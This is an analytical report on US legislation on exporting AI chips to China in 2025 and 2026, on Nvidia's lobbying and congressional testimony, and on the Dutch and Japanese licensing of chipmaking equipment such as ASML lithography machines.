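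By then Nvidia was working on the B30A, a chip for China that used the Blackwell design. MacKenzie describes it as more powerful than both the H20 and the H100, the H200's predecessor. Trump had said in August that he might allow a weakened Blackwell, and on his way to meet Xi Jinping at the end of October he said they might discuss the chip. Moolenaar compared selling the B30A to giving Iran weapons-grade uranium. After the meeting, Trump said he and Xi had not talked about Blackwell, and he told a television interviewer that the United States would keep its most advanced chips for itself.

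It is hard to show that Congress changed Trump's mind, because the evidence is mostly timing. The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior advisers, who could make their case to him in private, had urged him not to raise the subject of Blackwell chips. Lawmakers' protests may have given the advisers an extra argument, since a Blackwell offer would have angered Republicans whose votes Trump needed on other things. His restraint covered only the top chips, and he approved the H200 less than six weeks later.

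### How the GAIN AI Act passed and then disappeared

The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones, initially got further than the letters. The Senate passed it 77 to 20 on 9 October 2025 as part of the defense bill. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025), the vote was a setback for an industry that had tried to block the measure. Two weeks later its lead sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, revised the text with changes that he said had "made it stronger in a lot of ways" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill*, 2025).

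The chip measure was a small part of the defense bill that received 77 votes. Republican Senator Tim Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. The day after the vote, the committee's *Scott Advances Housing, National Security, and Supply Chain Wins in NDAA* listed three of his top priorities in the bill: housing, land near military bases and industrial supply chains.

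Negotiators from the two houses then had to agree on a single text. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was at the Capitol on 3 December, the day Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept the measure out. The White House had also opposed it, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Nvidia's influence is difficult to separate from the White House's. A company can lobby against a provision and lose, but Republican leaders had little reason to fight a president of their own party over one page of a defense bill.

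The House passed the final bill by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025). Trump signed it on 18 December. The final bill left out the chip measure, but the Senate count was the same as in October, when the measure was included. That is a good reason not to read the October vote as 77 senators endorsing chip controls.

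### What the H200 decision changed

A group of senators from both parties had already prepared a replacement, the Secure and Feasible Exports Act, which they introduced on 4 December. It would have barred BIS for at least 30 months from licensing any chip more powerful than those already approved for China. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to write the existing restrictions into law. Four days after it was introduced, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales.

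Supporters of the controls saw from the H200 announcement how quickly a president could change them. On 19 December Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) describes the bill as a response to the H200 decision. Mast's sponsorship mattered because he is a Republican and, as chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, could schedule a committee vote on his own bill.

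The committee approved it 42–2 in January 2026. In March, the committee approved the Chip Security Act, the tracking bill, 42–0, according to Roll Call. It also advanced the MATCH Act, which would press allied governments to restrict chipmaking equipment.

| Date | Vote | Result | What members were voting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Senate | 77–20 | Defense bill with the GAIN AI Act |
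| December 2025 | Senate | 77–20 | Defense bill without it |
| January 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee | 42–2 | AI OVERWATCH Act |
| March 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee | 42–0 | Chip Security Act |
| July 2026 | House | 216–212 | House version of the next defense bill |

The committee votes are the best evidence in this list of support from both parties, because members were voting only on chip bills. But fewer than 50 people voted, and the committee's chair had written one of the bills. Members who expected the White House to stop a bill later could also vote for it without risking anything.

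### Into the defense bill again

In July 2026, supporters got all three bills into the manager's amendment to the Senate's defense bill. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill agree on in advance, so that the Senate can adopt them together. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, agreed to include the bills. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted, took this as a sign of broad support among senior senators and said it might force the administration to state a view publicly, which it had not yet done.

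The defense bill that carried the chip bills was in trouble for reasons unrelated to chips. On 14 July Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on it because they opposed its cost and the war with Iran, so those who wanted the chip bills were helping to hold them up. The House passed its own version of the defense bill that month by only four votes, largely along party lines (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

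Both sides used the delay to lobby. In August, the right-leaning groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action wrote to the House's Republican leaders in support of the three bills (Chalfant 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). Their support made it harder to dismiss the bills as a Democratic attack on Trump. In September, Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to get the provisions removed or softened (Mills 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*), an approach that had worked in 2025.

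Xi made a state visit to Washington that month. On 23 September, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and two other Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, held a news conference to demand votes on the bills. Schumer called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". Warren said that Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table" during the visit. White House spokesperson Kush Desai replied that Democrats had done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technology leave the country.

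The senators could not have expected a vote that week, since the defense bill was stuck until after the November elections. According to Roll Call, they wanted to pressure Trump in his dealings with Xi. They may also have wanted to warn Beijing that Congress could take back what Trump offered.

### Nvidia's bad November

Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. She was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, and US officials suspect her of spying for China. Huang told Congress he did not believe she was a spy and did not think he had given her sensitive information. He returned to his job 11 days after resigning, after a pressure campaign by Trump, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says Huang statement to Congress sounded 'very truthful'* (2026).

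On 19 November Mast published the license records, which included approvals for nearly 580,000 H200s. Two House committees then questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, the next day. Mast and Moolenaar said Teter's interview had shown a need for "stronger export controls" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). One of their concerns was that Nvidia had helped Alibaba negotiate the security conditions on its H200s.

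Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and blamed bad actors in a complicated supply chain. Senators from both parties did not accept this explanation (Touchberry, 2026, *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports*). Republican Pete Ricketts called for the committee to subpoena Nvidia board members. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

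The bills were already in the defense bill when the hearing began. Politico reported on the morning of 3 December that Scott had signaled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, relaying a Bloomberg report, writes that Scott approved the three bills shortly before he opened the hearing, and that House and Senate leaders had agreed to them before that.

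The last approval the bills needed was from Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Negotiators on a defense bill usually ask the leaders of other committees before adding provisions in those committees' areas, and the Banking Committee oversees export controls. Its chair can therefore stop a measure that most of the Senate supports, much as a committee chair can hold up an arms sale. Scott said in his opening statement that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

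The scandal probably still helped. It made Nvidia a less persuasive critic of the bills while negotiators were deciding what to keep, and it let Republicans support tighter controls by criticizing a company instead of the president. But the bills had reached the manager's amendment four months before the scandal broke. The ban had also become shorter and the certifications for other chips had become easier to give, so a senator close to the White House had less to object to than in January.

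### Did Nvidia change its position?

At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang of the fight over the GAIN AI Act. "Nvidia spent $5 million dollars, hired dozens of lobbyists," he said, and complained that Huang was "now" saying he supported the bill. Huang said he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal. The exchange leaves some doubt about what Nvidia supports, because the bill it fought in 2025 would have given American customers priority, while the Banks bill before Congress in 2026 would ban Blackwell sales.

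Nvidia had less to lose from the bills than a year earlier. It had stopped shipping H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, so opposing the bills would have used up goodwill in Congress to protect sales it was not making. It had also announced that week that it would make newer cloud companies abroad track their chips, which is close to what the Chip Security Act would require.

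But Huang was still interested in the Chinese market. Two days before the hearing, he told House members that permission to compete there had been "a big gift", and that the market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. When they asked about a hypothetical sale of Blackwell chips, he said Nvidia would pay the government 25% of the proceeds if asked. After the hearing, Banks told PBS News that Huang knew chips had gone to China and "wants to sell more" (*Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'*, 2026). The simplest reading is that Nvidia accepted a temporary ban it could no longer stop and still hopes to sell Blackwells later.

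### The White House case for selling

One of the administration's arguments is that the sales raise money for the government. Huang told House members that Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds from H200 sales, that he himself had suggested 15%, and that he accepted Trump's final figure of 25%. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to October. A 25% share of that would be $600 million, or about 45 minutes of federal spending. If Nvidia really could sell $100 billion of chips a year in China, the government's share would be $25 billion, but Beijing would have to let its companies buy them.

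Huang's account may also cause legal trouble. He described Nvidia getting permission to sell in return for payment, which makes it harder to claim that the 25% tariff is separate from the export license.

The other argument is that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology. In July 2025, Lutnick said he wanted them to become addicted to it. The reasoning is that developers write their software for Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's programming tools, so they would have to rewrite and retest a lot of it to switch to Huawei chips. As long as they stay with Nvidia, Huawei loses orders that would have helped pay for better chips, and Nvidia can spend the money on its own research.

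Keeping China dependent on American chips works only if China allows it. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found Lutnick's remark insulting, which contributed to their decision to discourage H20 purchases. H200 sales in China then made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call. A supporter of sales could reply that small sales also do little harm, and that Washington never tried selling chips good enough to keep Chinese companies as customers. That is possible, but China is short of computing power, so its companies have reason to buy whatever American chips they can get while the government keeps funding Chinese ones.

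The White House also denies that it has been lax. In September, Desai said the administration had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

### Chipmakers and AI companies

The chip industry opposed the GAIN AI Act, arguing that it would restrict competition and weaken innovation. In 2026, trade groups made a similar case against the three new bills and added that the bills would hand leadership in AI to foreign competitors. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged Congress to leave chip rules out of the defense bill in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026).

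These arguments are stronger against the tracking rule, which covers sales to friendly countries, than against the ban on Blackwell sales to China, which mostly blocks sales the administration had not allowed anyway. The industry's remaining worry about the ban is that Huawei would have the Chinese market to itself, but the dependence argument again holds only to the extent that Beijing is willing to let Nvidia in.

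AI companies have been divided. Anthropic was the notable exception to the industry lobbying in 2026, according to an Axios report cited by Roll Call. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. OpenAI and Google belong to the trade association that led the campaign against the tracking bill, though not every member necessarily agrees with its letter. In 2025, Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud business did too.

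All of these companies have money at stake. Microsoft and Amazon buy huge numbers of Nvidia chips, and the GAIN AI Act would have put them ahead of Chinese customers. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips. Nvidia earns more when more countries can bid for its products. These interests explain why the companies can support opposite policies while all describing their position as good for American leadership, though they don't make the companies' arguments wrong.

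### What lawmakers object to

Members of both parties say that American chips should not strengthen China's military, and Scott and Banks make this their main argument. The argument would apply to any sale of a powerful chip, whatever China gave in return.

Many Democrats also object to how the administration makes decisions. Warren says Congress should set AI export policy by law, and that Trump should not settle it in talks with China with technology executives present. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang's testimony showed that the administration had put national security "up for sale". Part of this is ordinary opposition politics, since some of the same Democrats said much less when the Biden administration allowed Nvidia to sell weaker chips to China.

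These different objections affect whether a member would accept looser chip controls in exchange for an AI safety agreement. A Republican who thinks H200s in China are dangerous would probably oppose the trade unless the agreement reduced a greater danger. A Democrat who objects to secret deals and payments might accept it if Congress had approved it. Krishnamoorthi's remark about bargaining chips was about raising revenue, although it sounds like a rejection of any trade.

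Public opinion favors restriction by a moderate margin. In a survey the Ronald Reagan Institute published on 3 December, 57% of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. Banks told an audience that "over 60 per cent" were against sending China the best chips, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He seems to have meant the 64% figure from a broader question about whether chip policy should put stopping China from gaining a military advantage ahead of letting American companies sell abroad.

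### Why use the defense bill?

A separate chip bill would need time on the Senate floor and usually 60 votes to end debate, and Trump could veto it without affecting anything else. Once the Blackwell ban is in the defense bill, he can veto the ban only by also rejecting military pay and weapons programs.

In December 2007 George W. Bush rejected a defense bill because one section would have exposed Iraq's assets to lawsuits in American courts. Congress passed the bill again the next month with a clause that let him waive the section for Iraq. A president with a narrow objection can therefore sometimes get a waiver by delaying the bill a few weeks.

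Trump had less success in December 2020, when he vetoed the defense bill over social media companies' legal protections and the names of military bases. The House, which had passed the bill 335 to 78, overrode him 322 to 87, and the Senate, which had passed it 84 to 13, overrode him 81 to 13. Most Republicans who had voted for the bill voted for it again against their own president, who was about to leave office. In December 2026 Trump had two years left, and Republicans had more reason to avoid a fight with him.

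Trump could also kill the defense bill by leaving it unsigned if Congress delivers it too late. An unsigned bill becomes law after ten days only if Congress is still in session, and this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it delivers the bill on 23 December or later, the ten days will run past that date. Congress could not override him, and the next Congress would have to start again. Delivering the bill by 22 December would avoid this, though a veto on the tenth day would still leave almost no time to override it.

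When House Republicans published the negotiated text on 8 December, neither house had held its final vote, so Trump had no bill to sign or veto. On 7 December, Scott had said the three chip bills could accompany the next legislation Trump signs, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

Trump's comments suggest that he dislikes the restrictions but does not think they are worth a veto. On 1 December he played down calls for tighter controls on Blackwell and said Nvidia had chips coming that would make it "obsolete fairly soon" (Stanciuc, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*, 2026). He seemed open to selling Blackwells to China after that, and an 18-month ban would still leave him time to do it. A few days later he said he had told Republicans to question Huang as they saw fit (Deccan Chronicle,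 *Trump Backs Nvidia's Jensen Huang Despite Bipartisan Grilling*, 2026).

Trump could also sign the bill and issue a signing statement, a written comment in which presidents often claim that parts of a new law interfere with their constitutional powers. He did this with the Russia sanctions law in 2017. The statement would show Beijing that he did not accept the limit, but it would not change the law or give Nvidia a license.

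## Which equipment controls belong to the Netherlands and Japan?

The bills in Congress deal mostly with chips that American companies design. China also wants better chipmaking machines, but a US president can't grant access to all of them because the Netherlands and Japan license some of the most important ones under their own laws.

Equipment matters to a bargain over chips because it determines how many chips China can make for itself. A shipment of H200s provides a fixed amount of computing power that loses value as newer chips appear, but a machine for making chips can run for many years. Khawam's estimates imply that Chinese factories will make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026. If China could make several times as many, it would have less reason to give anything up for American chips. The Dutch and Japanese controls therefore help keep a president's offer of chips valuable.

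### What the machines do

A lithography machine projects a tiny pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer or deposit new material on it, and the factory repeats the process for dozens of layers.

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometers, and the best, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes, use light of 13.5 nanometers.

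The Dutch export rules estimate the smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure with this formula:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. An immersion machine has an aperture of about 1.35, for which the formula gives 36 nanometers. The best DUV machines without water have an aperture of about 0.93, which gives 52 nanometers. The Dutch limit is 45 nanometers, so it covers immersion machines but not those without water. For a standard EUV machine, the formula gives about 10 nanometers.

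Chinese factories can print finer patterns than an immersion machine allows in one exposure by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* explains that even ASML's older immersion machines can make 7-nanometer-class chips this way. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, made the processor for Huawei's 2023 flagship phone at about that level. But each extra exposure takes time and must line up with the previous one to within a nanometer or two. The Dutch rules therefore also sort immersion machines by overlay, or how accurately a machine aligns one pattern with another.

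ASML dominates the market for immersion machines too, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*. Its Japanese rival Nikon has a small share. ASML had revenue of €32.7 billion in 2025. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports record sales of €11.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

Japanese firms are strongest in the steps around lithography. Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and develop the exposed pattern, and almost all of those used with EUV lithography. Screen, based in Kyoto, leads in wafer cleaning. Tokyo Electron also competes with the American firms Lam Research and Applied Materials in etching and deposition. China's own toolmakers have made good progress in etching and cleaning but much less in lithography, so Dutch machines would be the hardest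 for China to replace.

### From one missing license to a long list

The Dutch government imposed its first restriction by not renewing an export license. SMIC had ordered an EUV machine in 2018, and ASML's license to ship it expired in mid-2019. The first Trump administration had lobbied the Dutch government to stop the sale. Reuters reported in January 2020 that US officials had also checked whether American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value, which would have let them block the sale under US law. The machine fell short of that threshold, so they needed the Dutch government to block it. According to teiss, the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer.

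The Biden administration's controls of October 2022 stopped American toolmakers from supplying China's most advanced factories, but left foreign toolmakers free to take over much of the business. On 27 January 2023, after talks in Washington, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding that the two allies would introduce their own controls. The governments never published a text, so it is unclear what Washington offered in return, or whether an ally has to consult the others before loosening its rules.

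| In force | Government | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | License requirement for 23 kinds of equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Newer immersion machines and some deposition tools |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Older immersion machines |
| September 2024 | Japan | Some electron microscopes and technology for newer transistors |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Inspection tools, more deposition tools, and upgrades that speed up lithography |
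| May 2025 | Japan | Further semiconductor items |
| November 2025 | European Union | Newer immersion machines join the EU's common list |
| November 2026 | European Union | More items for EUV, deposition and wafer cleaning |

Of Japan's 23 controlled items, 11 are for deposition, three for etching and three for cleaning. Four relate to lithography, including coating machines for EUV, and the last two cover heat treatment and inspection.

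The Dutch list was narrower. *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), the original rule, covered immersion lithography machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometers or less, which meant ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. The government expected 24 license applications at first and about 20 a year after that.

In October 2023 Washington went further on its own and required US licenses for shipments of two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, to advanced Chinese factories. Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) reported that the Dutch government took over the licensing of both in September 2024. It did this by extending its rule to machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nanometers. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) forecast nine license applications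 at first and then five a year.

For about a year, the US government could approve or refuse sales of the 1980i to advanced Chinese factories, and a president could have traded an approval for something from Beijing. Since September 2024, the Dutch trade minister has made that decision, so a president can no longer offer approval in a deal.

The next extension also affected machines China already owned. Under Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), ASML needs a license to export equipment that raises the hourly output of a controlled lithography machine by as little as 1%.

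### Who decides a license?

EU Regulation 2021/821 on dual-use goods requires a license for everything on a common list. Article 9 lets a member state control additional goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power for its equipment rules, through article 4 of its decree on strategic goods. The exporter applies to Dutch Customs and names the buyer and the end user, and the decision is made in the name of the minister for foreign trade. An exporter can also file a trial application to learn in advance how the government would respond, according to the Dutch tax authority's (Belastingdienst) application form.

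In November 2025, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) moved the newer immersion machines to the EU's common list and kept the older ones on the Dutch list. The EU had waited for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls. Russia is a member and kept vetoing additions, so the European Commission went ahead without waiting for agreement, according to Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry body.

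The Dutch minister could therefore drop the license requirement for a 1980i with a new ministerial rule, but would need the Commission to change the EU list before doing the same for a 2000i. Moving a machine to the EU list makes the requirement harder to abolish, but the minister still decides on individual licenses for both machines and can approve a sale.

The latest EU update took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade software company AEB, lists new entries for EUV lithography, single-wafer cleaning, and depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, two metals that chipmakers use in advanced wiring.

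In Japan, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) decides which machines need an export license. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires a license for exports that could threaten international peace and security, a cabinet order sets the broad categories, and a METI ordinance specifies the machines. METI added the 23 items to that ordinance, so it could remove them without a vote in parliament. It offers simpler licensing for 42 friendly countries and regions, but exports to China need individual licenses.

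Neither country's rules name China. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in written answers in May 2026 that Dutch policy is "country-neutral", that officials judge each application on its merits, and that an export control is not an export ban (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*). A Dutch minister could therefore approve a machine for a Chinese factory without changing any written policy. The US government, by contrast, often starts from a presumption of denial.

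Linking export licences to Chinese concessions would be harder to justify under Dutch law than under American law. The Dutch national controls are legally based on public security, and an exporter can challenge a refusal in court. If the minister licensed an EUV machine in return for a Chinese promise on AI safety, the minister would have to explain how that promise made the machine less dangerous. A promise to keep the resulting chips away from the military would fit the rules more easily.

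### Three things China might ask for

If Beijing asked for an EUV machine in exchange for an AI agreement, ASML would need a license from the Dutch minister to export it. The Chinese factory would also need Tokyo Electron's EUV coating equipment, which Japan's METI would have to approve. The US president's consent might have no legal effect. ASML builds the machine's light source in San Diego, but American parts in a finished foreign machine generally bring it under US rules only if they exceed 25% of its value. Officials checked the American share before 2020, and it may be different in current models. BIS could also claim control through the foreign direct product rule, but it has exempted chipmaking equipment exported from the Netherlands and Japan because both countries have their own controls.

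ASML's *Announcement* (2024) explained that the company would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licenses to export its older 1970i and 1980i immersion machines. The US rule does not apply when the exporting country has the machine on its own control list. If the Dutch took the 1980i off their list, the US requirement would return. But if they kept it on the list and approved every application, the US rule still would not apply, and Washington would have to change it to stop the sales.

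The president has more power over servicing. If an immersion machine breaks down in an advanced SMIC factory, it might need a lens part from the Netherlands and a laser part from California. The lens part may need a Dutch license, because the Dutch rules cover specially designed components as well as the software and technology needed to use the machine. The laser part needs a US license even if ASML ships it from a warehouse in the Netherlands, because the 25% test applies to American parts built into a foreign product, and a spare part shipped separately is still an American product. BIS also restricts Americans who support advanced Chinese factories, though it exempts many who work for companies based in allied countries.

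| China's request | Allied permission | US permission | What a president could deliver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machine | Dutch license, and a Japanese one for the coating equipment | Not on account of US parts, if they stay at or below 25% | Nothing |
| Older immersion machine | Dutch license | None while the Dutch list it | Nothing |
| Servicing at an advanced factory | Dutch license for controlled parts, software and technology | License for American spare parts | The American parts |

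More than 300 ASML machines operate in China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips they produce would start falling within 12 to 18 months. The two big Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a promise of new ones would be worth less to them than a promise of continued servicing. Washington was already focused on servicing in 2024, when Fortune reported that the Biden administration was sending officials to The Hague to press for limits on it.

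A president could still offer Beijing equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research without asking any ally. But a chip factory needs a complete set of tools, and American etching machines can't replace an ASML scanner.

### What if an ally loosened first?

A US president's bargaining power also depends on Dutch and Japanese licensing decisions. The Dutch government could approve 1980i sales to SMIC while the United States was refusing H200 licenses, or Japan's METI could approve sales of more Tokyo Electron machines. Either decision would help China make its own chips and so weaken a president's offer of American ones. It would also show the Chinese government that it might get some of what it wants without a deal with the United States.

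Both allies have their own reasons to be careful. The Netherlands argued when it introduced its rule in 2023 that advanced chips could make a crucial contribution to weapons, and that it had to check who would use the chipmaking machines. In September 2024, then trade minister Reinette Klever said the country's leading position "entails certain responsibilities", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024).

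They also want good relations with the United States. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that Sjoerdsma signed the declaration in Washington while visiting to lobby against the MATCH Act, which would press allies to match US equipment controls.

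US officials also monitor how well the Dutch controls work. That month Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China, which ASML denied (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). If Lutnick were right, Dutch control over new EUV sales would matter somewhat less, though one machine without regular parts and servicing would not produce many chips.

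### Money and minerals

ASML's sales in China give the Dutch government a reason not to tighten its rules much further. China provided 33% of the company's revenue in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that the bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. Those losses seem too large to come from servicing alone, so the estimate probably includes machines that Chinese customers would stop buying.

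But ASML depends less on China than it did. It expects China's share of its sales to fall to around 20% in 2026, while demand for AI chips elsewhere pushes its total sales to new records. That makes it easier for the Dutch government to refuse Chinese requests and for the company to survive stricter rules.

Tokyo Electron has been even more exposed to China, which accounted for about 40% of its sales in the year to March 2025. Most of those sales were of equipment for older kinds of chips that the controls don't cover.

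China can also withhold materials. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rule, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers and defense companies use. It cited national security, but the timing looks like a warning. Bloomberg reported that Toyota privately told Japanese officials in 2024 that China might cut off minerals carmakers need if Japan tightened its chip controls again. Japan took the risk seriously because China had held back rare earths during a territorial dispute in 2010, but it still added more items to its export controls in 2025.

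China's commerce ministry also protested the Dutch extension of September 2024, saying it was "dissatisfied" and accusing Washington of coercing other countries, Reuters reported. China has since issued a decree that allows countermeasures against foreign laws whose reach abroad it considers unlawful. Sjoerdsma told parliament in June 2026 that China plans to list foreign organizations that help carry out such laws. ASML may therefore be safer following a Dutch rule than an American one, which gives the Dutch government another reason to prefer its own licenses.

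### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers and finishes most of them in China. The BIS subsidiaries rule of 29 September 2025 applied to Nexperia because Wingtech was on the Entity List. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of goods to give itself the power to block major decisions at the company.

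The Dutch government said it was worried that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would move technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting on American orders. Court documents later showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that the company would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption from the rule. The government could have been responding to both its own concerns and American pressure.

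China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Carmakers warned of shortages, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. China began allowing exports again under the truce that suspended the subsidiaries rule. The Dutch suspended their order on 19 November, but the fight over control of the company continued.

The dispute showed the Dutch government how much damage a technology measure against a Chinese company could cause, even though lithography was not involved. Much of that damage fell on carmakers in other countries. The United States and China also settled part of the problem between themselves, so a Dutch minister had reason to worry that the United States might drop a policy after an ally had already been harmed by supporting it.

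### Pressure on Japan

Japan's recent troubles with China began in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. AsiaOne's *China imposes export controls on 40 Japanese entities as tensions with Tokyo* (2026) links that remark to the tensions behind new Chinese measures in June 2026. China banned exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese organizations and put another 20 on a watch list, according to *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (闫, 2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily.

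In September China made importers pay deposits of up to 99.2% on Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to make chips. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports of a* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that Beijing called the deposits a provisional step in a case about unfairly cheap imports. Japanese exporters such as Shin-Etsu Chemical will lose business, but Chinese chipmakers may also have to pay more.

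Beijing could offer to lift these measures if Tokyo approved more equipment exports. A Japanese government in a dispute with China over Taiwan would find that offer hard to accept, because it would look like giving in on security. It would have the same difficulty if a US president asked it to license machines as part of a deal with Beijing.

### How the allies responded to American loosening

The Netherlands kept its equipment rules in place when Washington began allowing sales of H20s and then H200s to China. The EU added more items to its control list in November 2026, but this is weak evidence of a deliberate response to Washington, since the EU usually updates the list every year.

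European politicians have cited Nvidia's chip sales to China to argue against further US demands. IO+, summarizing a Politico report, reports the complaint that the MATCH Act would target ASML's machines while Nvidia can still sell advanced chips to China. European Parliament members Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands and Bernd Lange of Germany argued that such selective enforcement could damage trust in American leadership on technology. In November, Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to".

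The complaint is partly unfair, because a machine can do more than a chip to make China self-sufficient. David Sacks's argument for selling chips depends on that difference, since better machines would help Chinese companies do without American chips. But it is awkward to ask ASML to give up sales of a machine designed in the 2010s while Nvidia sells China a much newer product.

Given its dispute with Beijing, Japan has little reason to loosen its controls on China, whatever Washington does about chips. The Netherlands therefore seems the greater risk to a president's bargaining position, because its minister already decides case by case and could approve a few more of the older machines without announcing any change.

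## Can Washington make its allies keep their controls?

A Dutch minister can approve more exports of ASML's older machines to China without a US president's consent. Members of Congress from both parties want to change that with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries a deadline to match US controls on chipmaking equipment. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to their companies.

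Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the House bill in April 2026. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from his office, lists five Republican and five Democratic cosponsors. Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch lead the Senate version with Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim.

### The earlier practice of exempting allies

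Washington has usually exempted allies from its rules if they had adequate controls of their own. In February 2022 BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to a wide range of goods bound for Russia, but exempted more than 30 countries that had promised similar controls. South Korea, which was not among them, announced its own controls within days, and BIS exempted it too in early March.

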